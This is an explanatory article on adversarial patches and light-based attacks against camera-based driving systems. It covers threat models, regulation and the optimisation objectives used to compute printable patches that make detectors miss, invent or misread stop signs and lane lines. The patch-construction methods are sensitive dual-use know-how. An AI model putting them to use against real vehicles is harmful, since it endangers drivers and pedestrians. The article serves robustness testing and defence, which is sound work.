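# Adversarial patches on road signs and the robustness of camera-based driving systems

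## How a driving system reads a sign and how a patch can mislead it

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern, confined to one area of a scene, computed to make a neural network give a wrong output. On a road, it can be a sticker on a stop sign or a poster that covers the sign's whole face. According to *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner, 2023), road signs attract this research because anyone can print a sign and only a camera can read one, so lidar (which measures distances with laser light) cannot correct the camera's mistake.

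Many ordinary cars now read road signs. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, found direct evidence that at least 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States use windshield cameras to do this. Some cars only show a symbol on the dashboard. Others use the result to control the brakes, and in those cars the harm a patch can do depends on the software between the camera and the brakes.

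### One stop sign through a modular stack

The driving stack is the software that turns sensor data into steering and braking. In a modular stack, separate parts pass on readable results, such as a list of detected signs. Suppose a car with one approaches a stop sign at 30 mph.

The camera delivers a stream of frames, each a grid of numbers for colour and brightness. A detector, a neural network trained on labelled pictures, draws a box around each object it finds and attaches a class name and a confidence score. Some systems use one network to locate the sign and another, a classifier, to name it. Distance strongly affects detection even when the sign is unaltered. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, filmed a clean stop sign from the driving lane and ran two common detectors on the video. The older one, YOLO v2, found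 the sign in every frame within 10 metres, in 31.3% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, and in none beyond that. Its successor, YOLO v3, found it in every frame out to 20 metres.

The tracker then links the boxes from successive frames into a single object and can keep following it through some frames where the detector misses it. The planner uses that object and its position to work out where the car must stop and how fast it should approach. A controller turns the planned speeds into braking. At 30 mph the car in that study needed about 15 metres to stop, so even a correct detection is too late if it first arrives at 10 metres.

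Tesla's *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control*, an instruction page for the Model S, describes a feature that uses the forward cameras and GPS data, displays a red line where the car will stop, and then slows the car to that line. If no red line appears, the car does not slow. The page warns that the feature may detect a stop sign wrongly and brake unexpectedly. Map data partly backs up the cameras by improving accuracy, but even the newest maps lack some stop signs, so the feature still relies heavily on the cameras.

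### The same sign in other designs

An end-to-end model is a single trained network that turns camera images into a planned path or control commands. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) names two main ways to train one: imitation learning, in which the network learns to copy recorded human driving, and reinforcement learning. Such a model may not draw a box around a sign or label it. According to the release notes for *openpilot 0.9.0*, an open-source driver-assistance system from the company comma.ai, developers trained a model to drive at the speed a human would choose and found that it had learned to stop at stop signs without explicit instruction about them. Testers of that model can check whether the path or speed it produced was wrong, but not whether it missed the sign.

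Engineers can add a readable output afterwards. *Real-Time End-to-End Stop Sign and Traffic Light Detection Development and Vehicle Testing* describes an openpilot model with an extra stop-sign output, which its developers ran on a 2025 Nissan Leaf. The model produces this output alongside its driving outputs, using shared features, so a correct stop-sign report does not guarantee a correct path.

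A vision-language driving model is built on a network that handles both images and text, and it can state its reasons in words. *BLUE* (2026) describes such models as writing a scene description or a chain of reasoning before they produce control outputs. The model may respond to a stop sign by writing a phrase ("stop sign ahead, slow down") before it issues a braking command, so a patch could corrupt the words, the action or both. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, separates models that reason and plan in a single network from systems in which a slow language model guides a fast planner.

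A reinforcement learning policy is a rule for choosing actions, trained by trial and reward, usually in simulation. *Emerging Threats in Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes this training in terms of a driving state, an action taken in that state, and the reward that followed. The policy responds to a stop sign only to the extent that rewards trained it to. If the simulator deducted points whenever the car crossed the line without stopping, training will have made the policy more likely to brake in states that contain the sign. Because reinforcement learning is a training method rather than a software architecture, such a policy can also be an end-to-end model.

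Production cars mix these designs. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a robotaxi system in which one component fuses camera, lidar and radar data into explicit objects and embeddings, which are learned lists of numbers with no fixed human meaning. A vision-language model provides hints about rare scenes. Waymo trains the software driver with reinforcement learning in simulation, and a separate layer checks each path the driver proposes. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that the company treats its detailed maps as another input, like a sensor. NVIDIA sells a platform that runs a safety-certified perception and planning stack alongside an end-to-end stack that includes a vision-language model. The platform is making its debut in the Mercedes-Benz CLA.

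Companies disagree about how far to go towards a single network. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) lists Tesla, Wayve and Waabi among those pursuing end-to-end networks, and quotes a Waymo vice president who says pure end-to-end systems do not meet his company's safety bar. Waymo has a commercial interest in that view because it sells a rival product. The status of end-to-end models has changed since 2022, when *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a review of 53 papers on attacks and defences, described them as used only for demonstrations.

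### Why a small change of input can flip the output

The simplest account comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, and it needs only a weighted sum. Imagine a crude sign recogniser that multiplies every number in the image by a weight, adds up the results, and reports a stop sign if the total is above zero:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

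An attacker who can change each input by at most ε does the most damage by moving every input by the full ε in whichever direction lowers the score. With n inputs and weights of average size m, the score then falls by ε × m × n. Since n grows with the size of the image, the same ε can lower the score more in a larger image.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 values, which we can scale to run from 0 to 1. In this illustrative example, the weights have an average size of 0.01 and a clean photograph of the stop sign scores +3. The smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can record is 1/255, and shifting a single value by that much moves the score by only about 0.00004. But if every value shifts by 1/255 in the direction that lowers the score, the total change is 150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255, or about 5.9, and the score drops from +3 to −2.9. The system no longer recognises the stop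 sign, although a person would see no difference. Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by about 0.015 if all the weights are equally large.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that real networks, though not weighted sums, behave enough like them to be attacked using a linear approximation alone, because designers favour nearly linear parts that are easier to train. They tested such an attack on handwritten digits, and a maxout network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images. When they trained the same kind of network on attacked images, its error under attack fell to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same maximum size left the error at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise. This comparison is probably the most useful result for anyone testing a driving system, because it means that resistance to rain, grain and blur is poor evidence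 of resistance to a computed pattern.

*Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) discusses the linear account alongside two competing explanations: that adversarial images lie in rare pockets of the space of possible inputs, and that networks rely on features that predict the label but are easily disrupted.

A faint change to every pixel is hard to reproduce on a real road. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, listed the obstacles: an attacker cannot repaint the background behind a sign, a camera may not register so slight a change, and printers reproduce colours imperfectly. A patch avoids the first two by changing a few pixels a lot. In the example above, a patch over 2% of the image covers about 3,000 values. If it moves them by an average of 0.5 in the harmful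 direction, the score falls by 3,000 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 15, more than twice the effect of the invisible change. However, people can see the patch. It must also keep working as the car approaches and the sign grows and tilts in the frame, so attackers optimise the pattern over many views at once.

### What an attack aims at and what the attacker knows

A hiding attack makes the system miss a real sign or object. A car that misses a stop sign, for example, may drive through a junction. An appearing attack, which *TPatch* (2024) calls a creating attack, makes the system report a sign or object that is not there. A false stop sign may make the car brake hard in moving traffic. An altering attack makes a classifier mislabel a real object, such as by identifying a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

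An attacker with white-box access can see the model's internals, including its weights, and can use them to compute directly which changes will cause errors. For an attacker with only black-box access, who cannot see the internals, one option is transfer, which means computing the patch on an open model and hoping that it also works on the closed one. Wang and colleagues used transfer to test cars on sale because manufacturers keep their software closed. A failed transfer provides some evidence about what an outsider could do with that patch, but little evidence about whether the closed model would withstand a patch made for it.

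Tests also differ in where they measure an attack's effect. A component-level result concerns one network's output, such as the share of frames in which a detector misses the sign. A system-level result concerns what the whole vehicle does, such as whether it crosses the stop line. Shen and colleagues describe two gaps that an attack must cross to have a system-level effect. The attacker must first find a physical action in the street that produces the required pixels, and the network's wrong output must then carry through the rest of the system to change how the vehicle drives. It may not do so if the detector misses the sign only from far away, or if the tracker bridges the missing frames. *AD²* (2026) observed that most earlier work tested single modules in isolation and not the resulting driving.

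### Two experiments from 2017

The name and the general method come from *Adversarial Patch* (2017), by Brown, Mané and colleagues at Google. Earlier attacks had mostly disguised one particular image. The Google group computed a round, garish sticker that would make an image classifier output "toaster" whatever else was in view. A photograph of a banana on a table scored 97% for "banana", but with the printed sticker beside the fruit, the classifier output "toaster" with 99% confidence. They also tested a black-box version, computed on four networks and tried on a fifth. It worked far better than pasting in a picture of a real toaster, though it needed a larger area than white-box attacks on a single image do. They attributed the effect to how classifiers are trained. A classifier that must give one label per picture learns to detect the most conspicuous item, and the patch is more conspicuous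 to the network than any real object. This reasoning applies less well to a detector, which can report several objects at once.

Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers, designed to pass for graffiti, on a real stop sign to make a classifier read it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. The attack succeeded in 100% of the images taken from fixed positions and 84.8% of the video frames sampled from a moving car, counting only images where the classifier had read the clean sign correctly under the same conditions. The figures became famous, but the set-up was modest. The researchers had built the classifier themselves, had full access to its internals, and cropped the sign out of each picture by hand. A person drove the car at no more than 20 mph while a phone camera recorded the video. According to Pavlitska and colleagues, other researchers soon reported that standard detectors withstood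 posters of this kind, then fooled a detector themselves.

Neither experiment was connected to a car's brakes. In 2023, Wang and colleagues tested earlier stop-sign attacks on a simulated car with a tracker, planner and controller. The most effective attack defeated its detector 71.2% of the time, but the car still stopped at the line in every run. They then redesigned the attacks to account for the vehicle's braking, which raised the rate of violations by around 70%. Fooling the detector had not been enough to make the car run the stop sign, but stopping under the older attacks did not show that the car could withstand new ones. Tests of each kind of driving system therefore need to check whether a misread sign leads to a wrong action.

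## Choosing which attacks to test against

A tester who says that a driving system withstands patches must also specify which attackers it withstands. A system may resist a vandal with a printer but fail against an engineer with a copy of the car's software. Security researchers call a written description of the attacker a threat model. For an attack on the road, it covers the attacker's goal, knowledge of the driving system's model, access to the scene and budget, as well as how long the attack stays in place and how visible it is to people.

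### Writing down the attacker

An attack's goal determines what counts as success. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes targeted attacks, which must cause one particular error, from untargeted attacks, which succeed with any error. Making a classifier label a stop sign as a 50 km/h limit is harder than making it misclassify the sign in any way, so success rates for the two goals are not comparable.

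*Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) set a demanding goal for an attack on automated lane centring, the driver-assistance feature that steers a car along the middle of its lane. The car had to leave its lane within 2.5 seconds, the average time a driver takes to react to a road hazard, which required a sideways drift of 0.735 metres on a highway and 0.285 metres on a local road. A distorted lane line did not count if the car stayed in its lane. Other goals need much longer tests. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), the attacker drives a vehicle that gradually diverts the victim's car onto a different route, over many cycles of perception, planning and control. A test that lasts a few seconds and records only collisions would not detect this attack.

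The attacker's knowledge determines how the tester computes the patch. Sato and colleagues assumed that the attacker could buy or rent the same car and reverse-engineer its software, which gives white-box access. Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues, in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2026), assumed only black-box access, in which the attacker could submit images to a sign classifier and read its probability for each class but could not see its weights. They suggest that an attacker might do this through a debug interface or by watching the dashboard of their own car. A dashboard shows which sign the car recognised but usually not the probabilities, so an attacker who relied on it would have less information than the experimenters did. A black-box test should therefore specify what the attacker sees after each attempt and how many attempts are allowed.

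Manufacturers can give a simulated attacker full access to their own models, and can check their tests by comparing this white-box attacker with a black-box one that lacks such access. The white-box attacker can always copy the black-box one, so a system should never appear to resist white-box patches better than black-box patches. When one does, Gilmer and colleagues call the result a hardness inversion and treat it as a sign that the test was incomplete. For example, the search for a white-box patch may have settled on a weak pattern.

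What the attacker can access determines what the tester has to vary. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) sorts attacks by whether they alter the scene, shine light into the camera at the moment of attack, or alter the camera itself. A patch on a sign can affect every car that passes, so a test needs several cameras and approach paths. A scratch on a lens affects only one car, but wherever it goes, so a test needs many different scenes.

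The attacker's budget limits the equipment a tester should assume. In their survey *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, Gupta and Passerone (2026) rate the capability needed to attack a camera as low, because a printed patch may be enough. They rate it as medium for lidar, because the attacker needs a calibrated laser, and medium to high for radar.

How long an attack stays in place affects both the conditions to test and the success rate the attacker needs. If 1,000 cars with the same software pass a sign each day, a patch that fools them on 1% of passes causes about ten failures a day, which may be enough for an attacker who wants to cause any crash. An attacker targeting one particular car needs a high success rate on a single pass. A patch left up for two weeks must work at noon, at dusk and in rain, whereas someone operating a projector can pick the best moment.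 The tester should average over conditions for the patch and use the attacker's preferred conditions for the projector.

Researchers are most often vague about how visible an attack may be. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish between changes that nobody could detect, inputs that only have to look unsuspicious, and inputs with no restriction. They looked for a real system whose attackers would need an undetectable change and found no compelling example. Sato and colleagues wanted their patch to pass for a dirty road repair, so they used only shades of grey, left the painted lane lines unchanged, and ran a user study on how the patch looked from the driver's seat. Such restrictions leave the attacker fewer patterns to choose from, so a system that resists disguised patches may still fail against conspicuous ones.

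For the stop sign in the earlier example, a complete description of the attack might read as follows. The attacker wants cars travelling at 30 mph to cross the line without stopping. They have an open-source detector but no access to the car's own model. They can spend $100 and fix one printed sheet to the sign at night, and they want the sheet to stay up for two weeks without drivers reporting it. The tester would compute the patch on the open-source detector, drive a car running the complete system towards the sign by day and by night, count the runs in which the car crosses the line without stopping, and ask people whether the sign looks wrong. A manufacturer worried about a better-informed attacker would repeat the test with a patch computed on its own model.

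### Known attacks, module by module

Patches can target more than signs. Gupta and Passerone cover attacks on the detection of signs, lanes, pedestrians and vehicles, and on detectors that locate objects in three dimensions. *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviews 48 studies and adds attacks on tracking speed and on depth estimated from a single camera. Most of those studies used recorded data or simulation, and a minority included physical tests. Gupta and Passerone also list attacks that corrupt training data, steal models or intercept messages. A patch test does not cover these because they do not work through the scene in front of the car.

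Hiding and altering attacks both change the face of the sign. Most patches cover the numbers or arrows in the middle, which is also where drivers look. In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) confined the pattern to the sign's edge and trained a network to match it to the surrounding colour and texture. Their best success rate against sign classifiers exceeded 90% with a limited number of queries. They also printed the patches and photographed them from several distances and angles, but did not test how a car would respond. Signs whose written words mislead a model that reads text need separate tests.

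An attack on a lane detector has to change the shape of the detected lane, because the detector outputs that shape and not a class name. In the system that Sato and colleagues studied, the steering could turn only 0.25 degrees every hundredth of a second, so an attack on a single frame at 45 mph moved the car sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres. The patch had to work on frame after frame, while the car's swerving changed the camera's view. The researchers used a model of the car's motion to predict those later views. They could not directly compute how each pixel affected the steering, so they optimised the patch to bend the detected lane instead.

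Researchers tested an adversarial road patch on openpilot in 80 scenarios taken from recordings of real drives. The patch pushed the car out of its lane in at least 97.5% of cases, in 0.903 seconds or less on average. In a simulator, the car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck in every run. For the test on a real car, the researchers injected traces of the attack into the vehicle instead of laying a printed patch on the road. The car hit dummy obstacles in all ten trials, even with automatic emergency braking switched on. The real-car test is strong evidence of what happens once the lane detector has failed, but weaker evidence that a printed patch would make it fail on a real road.

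**Pedestrians and vehicles.** A hiding patch lowers the detector's confidence in the person or car that carries it. Gupta and Passerone's survey describes a printed patch on a car's bonnet that made the YOLO v3 detector miss the car indoors and outdoors. Another pattern, similar to a QR code, hid people from infrared detectors across a range of angles in digital and physical tests. The survey also covers AdvRoad, an appearing attack that uses posters that blend into the road surface. Camera-based 3D detectors falsely detected objects where the posters lay, and AdvRoad's developers confirmed the effect in physical tests. Testers should therefore place some patches on empty road as well as on real objects.

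**Tracking.** An attacker can leave the real object visible and overload the tracker instead. Khan and colleagues describe attacks that fill the scene with false boxes, which delays detection because the software has more objects to follow. One research group tested this on recorded video and in a driving simulator. A test that only counts correct boxes would miss the delay, so it must also measure processing time, preferably on the car's own computer. At 30 mph (13.4 metres per second), a half-second delay would use up 6.7 of the 15 metres that the car in the earlier example needed to stop. Other attacks shift an object's tracked position into or out of the car's path.

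**Depth.** A stereo system estimates distance with two cameras mounted side by side. It finds the same point in both images and measures how far the point has shifted between them:

distance = f × B / d

Here f is the focal length in pixels, B is the gap between the cameras and d is the shift in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a gap of 0.3 metres, the back of a car 15 metres ahead shifts by 20 pixels. If the car has stripes on its back that repeat every 5 pixels, the software may match a stripe to its neighbour, which gives a shift of 25 pixels and a distance of 12 metres. A mismatch in the other direction gives 20 metres.

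*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, 2026) describes tests of this weakness by researchers led by Sara Rampazzi. They projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and the perception system underestimated the distance to part of the vehicle by enough to trigger automatic braking. They ran the tests in simulation and with a real vehicle at a controlled facility. The weakness affected both traditional algorithms and neural networks, and ordinary objects such as fences can trigger it. The attacker does not have to compute the pattern for a particular network, so a test limited to optimised patches would miss this simpler threat. Single-camera depth systems have different weaknesses. According to Khan and colleagues, patches on vehicles can mislead them, and so can everyday objects such as poles and ladders.

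### Printed patches compared with light

Light can change how a sign looks to a camera without a conspicuous sticker. These light-based attacks differ mainly in when they work and what the attacker must leave behind.

| Method | When it works | What must stay at the site | What people can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed patch | When the camera can see the pattern clearly | The patch | A sticker or altered sign, unless well disguised |
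| Retroreflective patch | At night, under headlights | The patch | Little by day |
| Infrared projection | When the camera lacks an infrared filter; weaker in bright surroundings | A powered light source | An apparently normal sign |
| Visible projection | When the projected light is bright enough compared with the surroundings | A projector | The projected image |

Retroreflective material sends light back towards its source. Tsuruoka, Sato and colleagues put patches of it on signs so that a car's own headlights would disturb the image from its camera. In a preliminary study, the attack always succeeded in digital simulation but at most 90% of the time in physical experiments. Testing only in daylight would not reveal this attack.

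Zimmer and colleagues shone an infrared torch through a printed transparent film onto a sign. Many camera sensors detect infrared light, which people cannot see. The equipment cost less than $50 and took tens of seconds to set up. Success rates reached 100% under some physical conditions, and the tests included a vehicle moving at up to 30 km/h. The method could also make the classifier mistake a sign for a specific other one, which earlier infrared laser attacks could not do. It works only on cameras without an infrared filter, which Zimmer and colleagues argue many cars lack because filters cost money and worsen vision in low light. A tester can check whether the car's camera has a filter, and needs to use that camera for the trial, because an ordinary colour photograph or a simulator that models only visible light may fail to capture the projected pattern.

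Visible projectors can place almost any image on a sign and leave no trace once switched off, but Zimmer and colleagues note that the light they need is conspicuous. Ji and colleagues add that optical attacks tend to need costly equipment and suitable lighting, although the infrared torch is cheap. Some light attacks need no projector. Gupta and Passerone describe one experiment in which a round mirror reflected sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and the classifier read it as 80 km/h. In another, called GhostStripe, LEDs flickered in a way people could not see, but the camera recorded coloured stripes across the sign because, like many cameras, it captured the image row by row.

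### The objection that an attacker could remove the sign

Gilmer and colleagues questioned whether attackers would bother with adversarial patterns on signs. Computing a subtle pattern takes expertise, and the pattern may fail on the real car. Knocking the sign over takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. An attacker could also put a bag over the sign or cover it with a picture of another one. Signs also blow down in storms, and some junctions lack signs they should have, so designers already have to build cars that cope without them. Gilmer and colleagues were mainly criticising defences against tiny changes to images, and they doubted the value of a sign recogniser that resisted such changes but read ordinary signs less accurately.

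*On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (2021) concludes that simple lines drawn on the road are less effective against lane detection than the dirty-road patch, but more worrying in practice because they are much easier to deploy.

One reply is that people are likely to notice a missing sign and replace it. Ji and colleagues argue that a patch hiding a sign's main content is also unlikely to go unnoticed for long, so they moved theirs to the edge. Gilmer and colleagues had already accepted part of this argument, agreeing that a less noticeable attack can last longer and be easier to deny. The user study by Sato and colleagues offers some evidence on what drivers notice, but a view from the driver's seat cannot show how long a patch would last before a road crew removed it.

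Another reply is that a computed pattern can affect machines alone. When the attack uses infrared light, human drivers still see a normal stop sign and stop, so traffic looks normal. This matters most for driverless cars. In a car with an attentive driver, the sign's normal appearance can work against the attacker, because the driver may see it and brake. Removing the sign would take the warning away from both driver and car. An infrared attack on a car with an attentive driver therefore has to take effect before the driver can respond, as Sato and colleagues required of theirs.

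Attacks that make a car read a false sign are harder to dismiss than attacks that hide one, because removing a sign cannot make a car read a stop sign as a speed limit, or a speed limit as an order to stop. Zimmer and colleagues consider such targeted errors more dangerous than a failure to recognise the sign. They also expect that a car will probably brake if it reads a 20 km/h sign where its map gives a limit of 80, though this is an assumption and not a test result. An attacker could put up a convincing counterfeit without any machine learning, and Gilmer and colleagues mention that people wear shirts printed with road signs. But human drivers would also see a counterfeit, whereas only the machine reads the false sign in a computed pattern.

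Gilmer and colleagues are right that a patch test needs an ordinary comparison, so the tester should repeat the car's approach with the sign removed and with it covered. If the car still stops, perhaps because its map records the junction, a patch that only hides the sign may pose little extra danger there. If the car drives through every time, a better sign detector would not solve the problem of missing signs. Their objection applies much less to appearing and altering attacks, because removing a sign cannot reproduce their effects. The tester should try those attacks separately even when the car handles a missing sign well.

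### What the rules require of manufacturers

UN Regulation No. 155 sets cybersecurity conditions for approving new vehicle types. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2023), 58 contracting parties applied it at the time of a June 2023 vote. The consolidated text, UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), requires the manufacturer to assess risks exhaustively, considering every threat listed in an annex "as well as any other relevant risk". The manufacturer must then add proportionate protections and test them before approval. It must also keep the assessment current, watch for new attacks and report at least once a year. The approval authority checks the documents and tests a sample of the protections. It must refuse approval if the manufacturer has not done the assessment or enough testing.

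The annex does not mention cameras, road signs, adversarial patterns or machine learning. Its closest entries concern interference with sensors and manipulation of the information they collect, and the example is a magnet that disturbs a gearbox sensor. An authority could still argue that the regulation covers a sticker on a public sign, because the sticker manipulates what the camera collects and manufacturers must consider other relevant risks in any case. This would be a better argument than the manufacturer's, because the regulation defines a threat broadly, as a potential cause of an unwanted incident. The manufacturer could argue that the sticker falls outside the regulation because cyber security is defined as protection from threats to electrical or electronic components. However, the regulation does not specify a patch test that the authority could demand.

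Recent amendments have not settled the matter. A supplement in force since January 2024 improved the explanations of spoofing, but the annex's spoofing entries deal with false messages, such as fake satellite positioning signals. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026) reports that a UN working party adopted another draft supplement in September 2026 to clarify the regulation's scope. The draft goes to a vote in March 2027.

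ISO/SAE 21434, an international standard for vehicle cybersecurity engineering, describes the process in more detail. Kayashima, Kawaguchi and colleagues explain that engineers must identify what needs protection, write threat scenarios, rate the impact and feasibility of each attack, and determine a risk value. They then set a cybersecurity goal if they decide to reduce the risk, or record a cybersecurity claim if they decide to share or accept it. The standard leaves the choice of method to them. Its published scope, given in SAE International's *Road Vehicles* (2021), covers electrical and electronic systems with their components and interfaces, and does not mention attacks on perception. ISO's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021) still lists the first edition as the published text, while Krzeszewski's *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434* (2025) presented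 work on a second.

Engineers who apply the standard commonly rate an attack's feasibility by the time it takes, the expertise and equipment it needs, the attacker's knowledge of the component and the window of opportunity. Most of the attacker description fits into these ratings. For the printed sheet on the stop sign, the equipment is cheap and the window is long, while the expertise and knowledge required depend on whether a patch computed on an open model transfers to the car. Visibility has no rating of its own but affects the window, because someone is likely to remove a conspicuous patch sooner.

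## Computing a test patch and measuring its effect on sign detection

After describing the attacker, the tester computes the strongest patch that attacker could plausibly make, prints it, and records how the sign detector responds. This component-level test shows which patches are worth testing on the whole vehicle.

### The objective

Most published patches come from the same kind of calculation. The software starts with an arbitrary pattern, pastes it into pictures of the scene, and adjusts its pixels little by little to make one number, the objective, as small as possible:

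objective(p) = average over views t of L( f( A(x, p, t) ) ) + a × TV(p) + b × NPS(p)

Here p stands for the patch's pixels and x for a photograph that contains the sign. A view t is a random choice of size, angle, position and brightness, and A pastes the patch onto the sign as it would look in that view. The network under attack is f. The loss L falls as the network's output gets closer to what the attacker wants. TV penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, NPS penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce, and a and b set how much each penalty counts. The calculation changes only the patch, not the network's weights.

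The loss depends on the attacker's goal. To make a classifier label a stop sign as a speed limit, the attacker can use the negative logarithm of the classifier's probability for "speed limit", which falls as that probability rises. Hiding a sign from a detector is harder, because a detector makes many predictions for each image. YOLO v2 divides the image into a 19 by 19 grid and predicts five boxes for each cell, so any of 1,805 boxes might report the sign. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, used the highest stop-sign probability in any box as their loss. Once that maximum falls below the detector's threshold, no box reports the sign. For an appearing attack, which makes the detector report a sign that isn't there, they first increased the network's confidence that some box held an object, and then the probability that the object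 was a stop sign.

Other detectors, such as Faster R-CNN, work in two stages, first proposing regions that may contain an object and then classifying each one. Several regions can cover the same sign, so *ShapeShifter* (Chen, Cornelius and colleagues, 2018) averaged the loss over all of them.

### Averaging over many views

Without the average over views, the calculation produces a pattern for a single photograph. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, notes that early adversarial images lost some of their effect when rotated or shifted. To address this, Anish Athalye and colleagues applied random distortions during the calculation and minimised the average loss over them in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017). They named the method expectation over transformation ("expectation" in mathematics means an average over random draws) and used it to make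 solid objects that fooled classifiers from many viewpoints.

An invented example shows how the average is useful and where it is limited. Suppose a detector reports a stop sign whenever its stop-sign probability is at least 0.25, and the tester considers three distances.

| Pattern | Near | Middle | Far | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
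| C | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.21 |

Using the near photograph alone would select patch A, which hides the sign only at that distance. Averaging the loss across distances rules out A but ranks C slightly ahead of B, even though B hides the sign at every distance and C fails in the far view. A patch with a low average loss can therefore fail at one of the distances.

Averaging over views still helps a great deal. In *Rogue Signs*, Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018) altered 1,000 images of German traffic signs with their own method, which averages over views, and with a standard method that does not, then randomly distorted the altered images. Of the images that had fooled the classifier before distortion, 89.75% of those made with the standard method no longer did so afterwards, compared with 3.6% of those made with the averaging method.

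A patch may fail in views not included in the calculation. Eykholt's group found that their first patterns for detectors stopped working when the sign moved to another part of the picture, so they added random positions and rotations to the calculation. Chen and colleagues did not simulate steep viewing angles, and when they photographed their three printed signs from 60 degrees to the side, the detector recognised all of them as stop signs.

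Researchers have disagreed about whether to photograph or simulate the different views of the sign. In their 2017 work on classifiers, Eykholt and colleagues argued that artificial distortions can miss physical effects, so they also used photographs of real signs taken from different distances and angles and in different light. Sitawarin and colleagues needed only one image of the sign and simulated the other views. When Eykholt's group later worked on detectors, they also simulated rotation and position, because aligning the pattern with the sign in every photograph had become too complicated. A manufacturer can take the photographs more easily, since it already has the car and the camera.

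### Keeping the pattern on the sign and making it printable

The full objective in the 2017 work was:

minimise over δ: λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS(M·δ) + average over i of J( f( xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ) ), y* )

The attacker adds a change δ to the image. The mask M is a grid of ones and zeros with the same dimensions as the image. Multiplying δ by M removes the change wherever the mask is zero, which confines it to the sign. The mask can also have a shape that people tend to ignore, such as graffiti. Each xᵢ is one of the photographs or simulated views, and Tᵢ rotates and scales the change to match the sign in it. J is the loss, and y* is the false label the attacker wants.

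The first term, λ‖M·δ‖, penalises large changes, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A smaller λ gives a more conspicuous pattern that works under more changes of view. Chen and colleagues compared two versions of a pattern meant to make Faster R-CNN detect a stop sign as a person. The bolder version succeeded in 87% of their indoor photographs, and the fainter one in 13%.

The non-printability score, NPS, compares each colour in the pattern with a list of colours that the printer can produce. For each pattern colour, it multiplies together the distances to all the printable colours, then adds up the results:

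NPS = sum over pattern colours c of ( |c − q₁| × |c − q₂| × … × |c − qₖ| )

If c matches any printable colour, one of the distances is zero, so the product is zero. Suppose a printer could produce only three greys, at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 on a scale from black (0) to white (1). The product would be zero for a pattern grey of 0.5 and 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.045 for pure white.

The smoothness penalty is total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of four pixels with the values 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 3, while the row 0, 0, 1, 1 has 1. At twice the distance, a camera might merge each pair of pixels into one. The first row would become grey (0.5, 0.5), while the second would keep its contrast (0, 1). Smoothness therefore affects a patch's range as well as its appearance. Eykholt's group found that the older size penalty produced speckled patterns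 that worked poorly from far away, and that replacing it with total variation increased the range of the attack.

### Gradients, substitutes and queries

To improve the patch, the software needs the gradient, which lists how a small change in each pixel would alter the loss. An attacker can compute the gradient from the target model, estimate it by trial and error, or substitute the gradient of another model.

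With white-box access, the software can compute the gradient exactly by working backwards through the network, provided each step of the detector has a usable gradient. The step that discards overlapping boxes often has none, because keeping or dropping a box is a yes-or-no decision. Chen and colleagues ran the first stage of Faster R-CNN, treated the surviving regions as fixed for that round, and computed gradients for the second stage only. A tester who handles such a step badly may produce a weak patch and wrongly conclude that the detector is robust. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) describes a software library with some of the necessary code, which averages a classifier's gradients over random transformations.

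An attacker without the target model's weights can compute the patch on a substitute model and rely on it transferring to the target. The substitute may be a public detector or a copy that the attacker trains. Pavlitska and colleagues describe an early attack in which Papernot and colleagues ran many images through a sign classifier, recorded the predicted labels, and trained their own network to reproduce them. This approach needs only those labels, but it assumes that both networks respond to the patch in similar ways.

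The weighted-sum recogniser from the earlier example shows how that assumption can fail. A patch over 2% of the image lowered its score by 15 because the patch changed every pixel it covered in the direction that reduced the score. If a second recogniser has weights of the same size, but only 60% of them have the same sign as the first one's, the matching 60% lower the score by 9 and the other 40% raise it by 6, for a net fall of 3. With 55% agreement, the score falls by 1.5, and the second recogniser still reports the stop sign.

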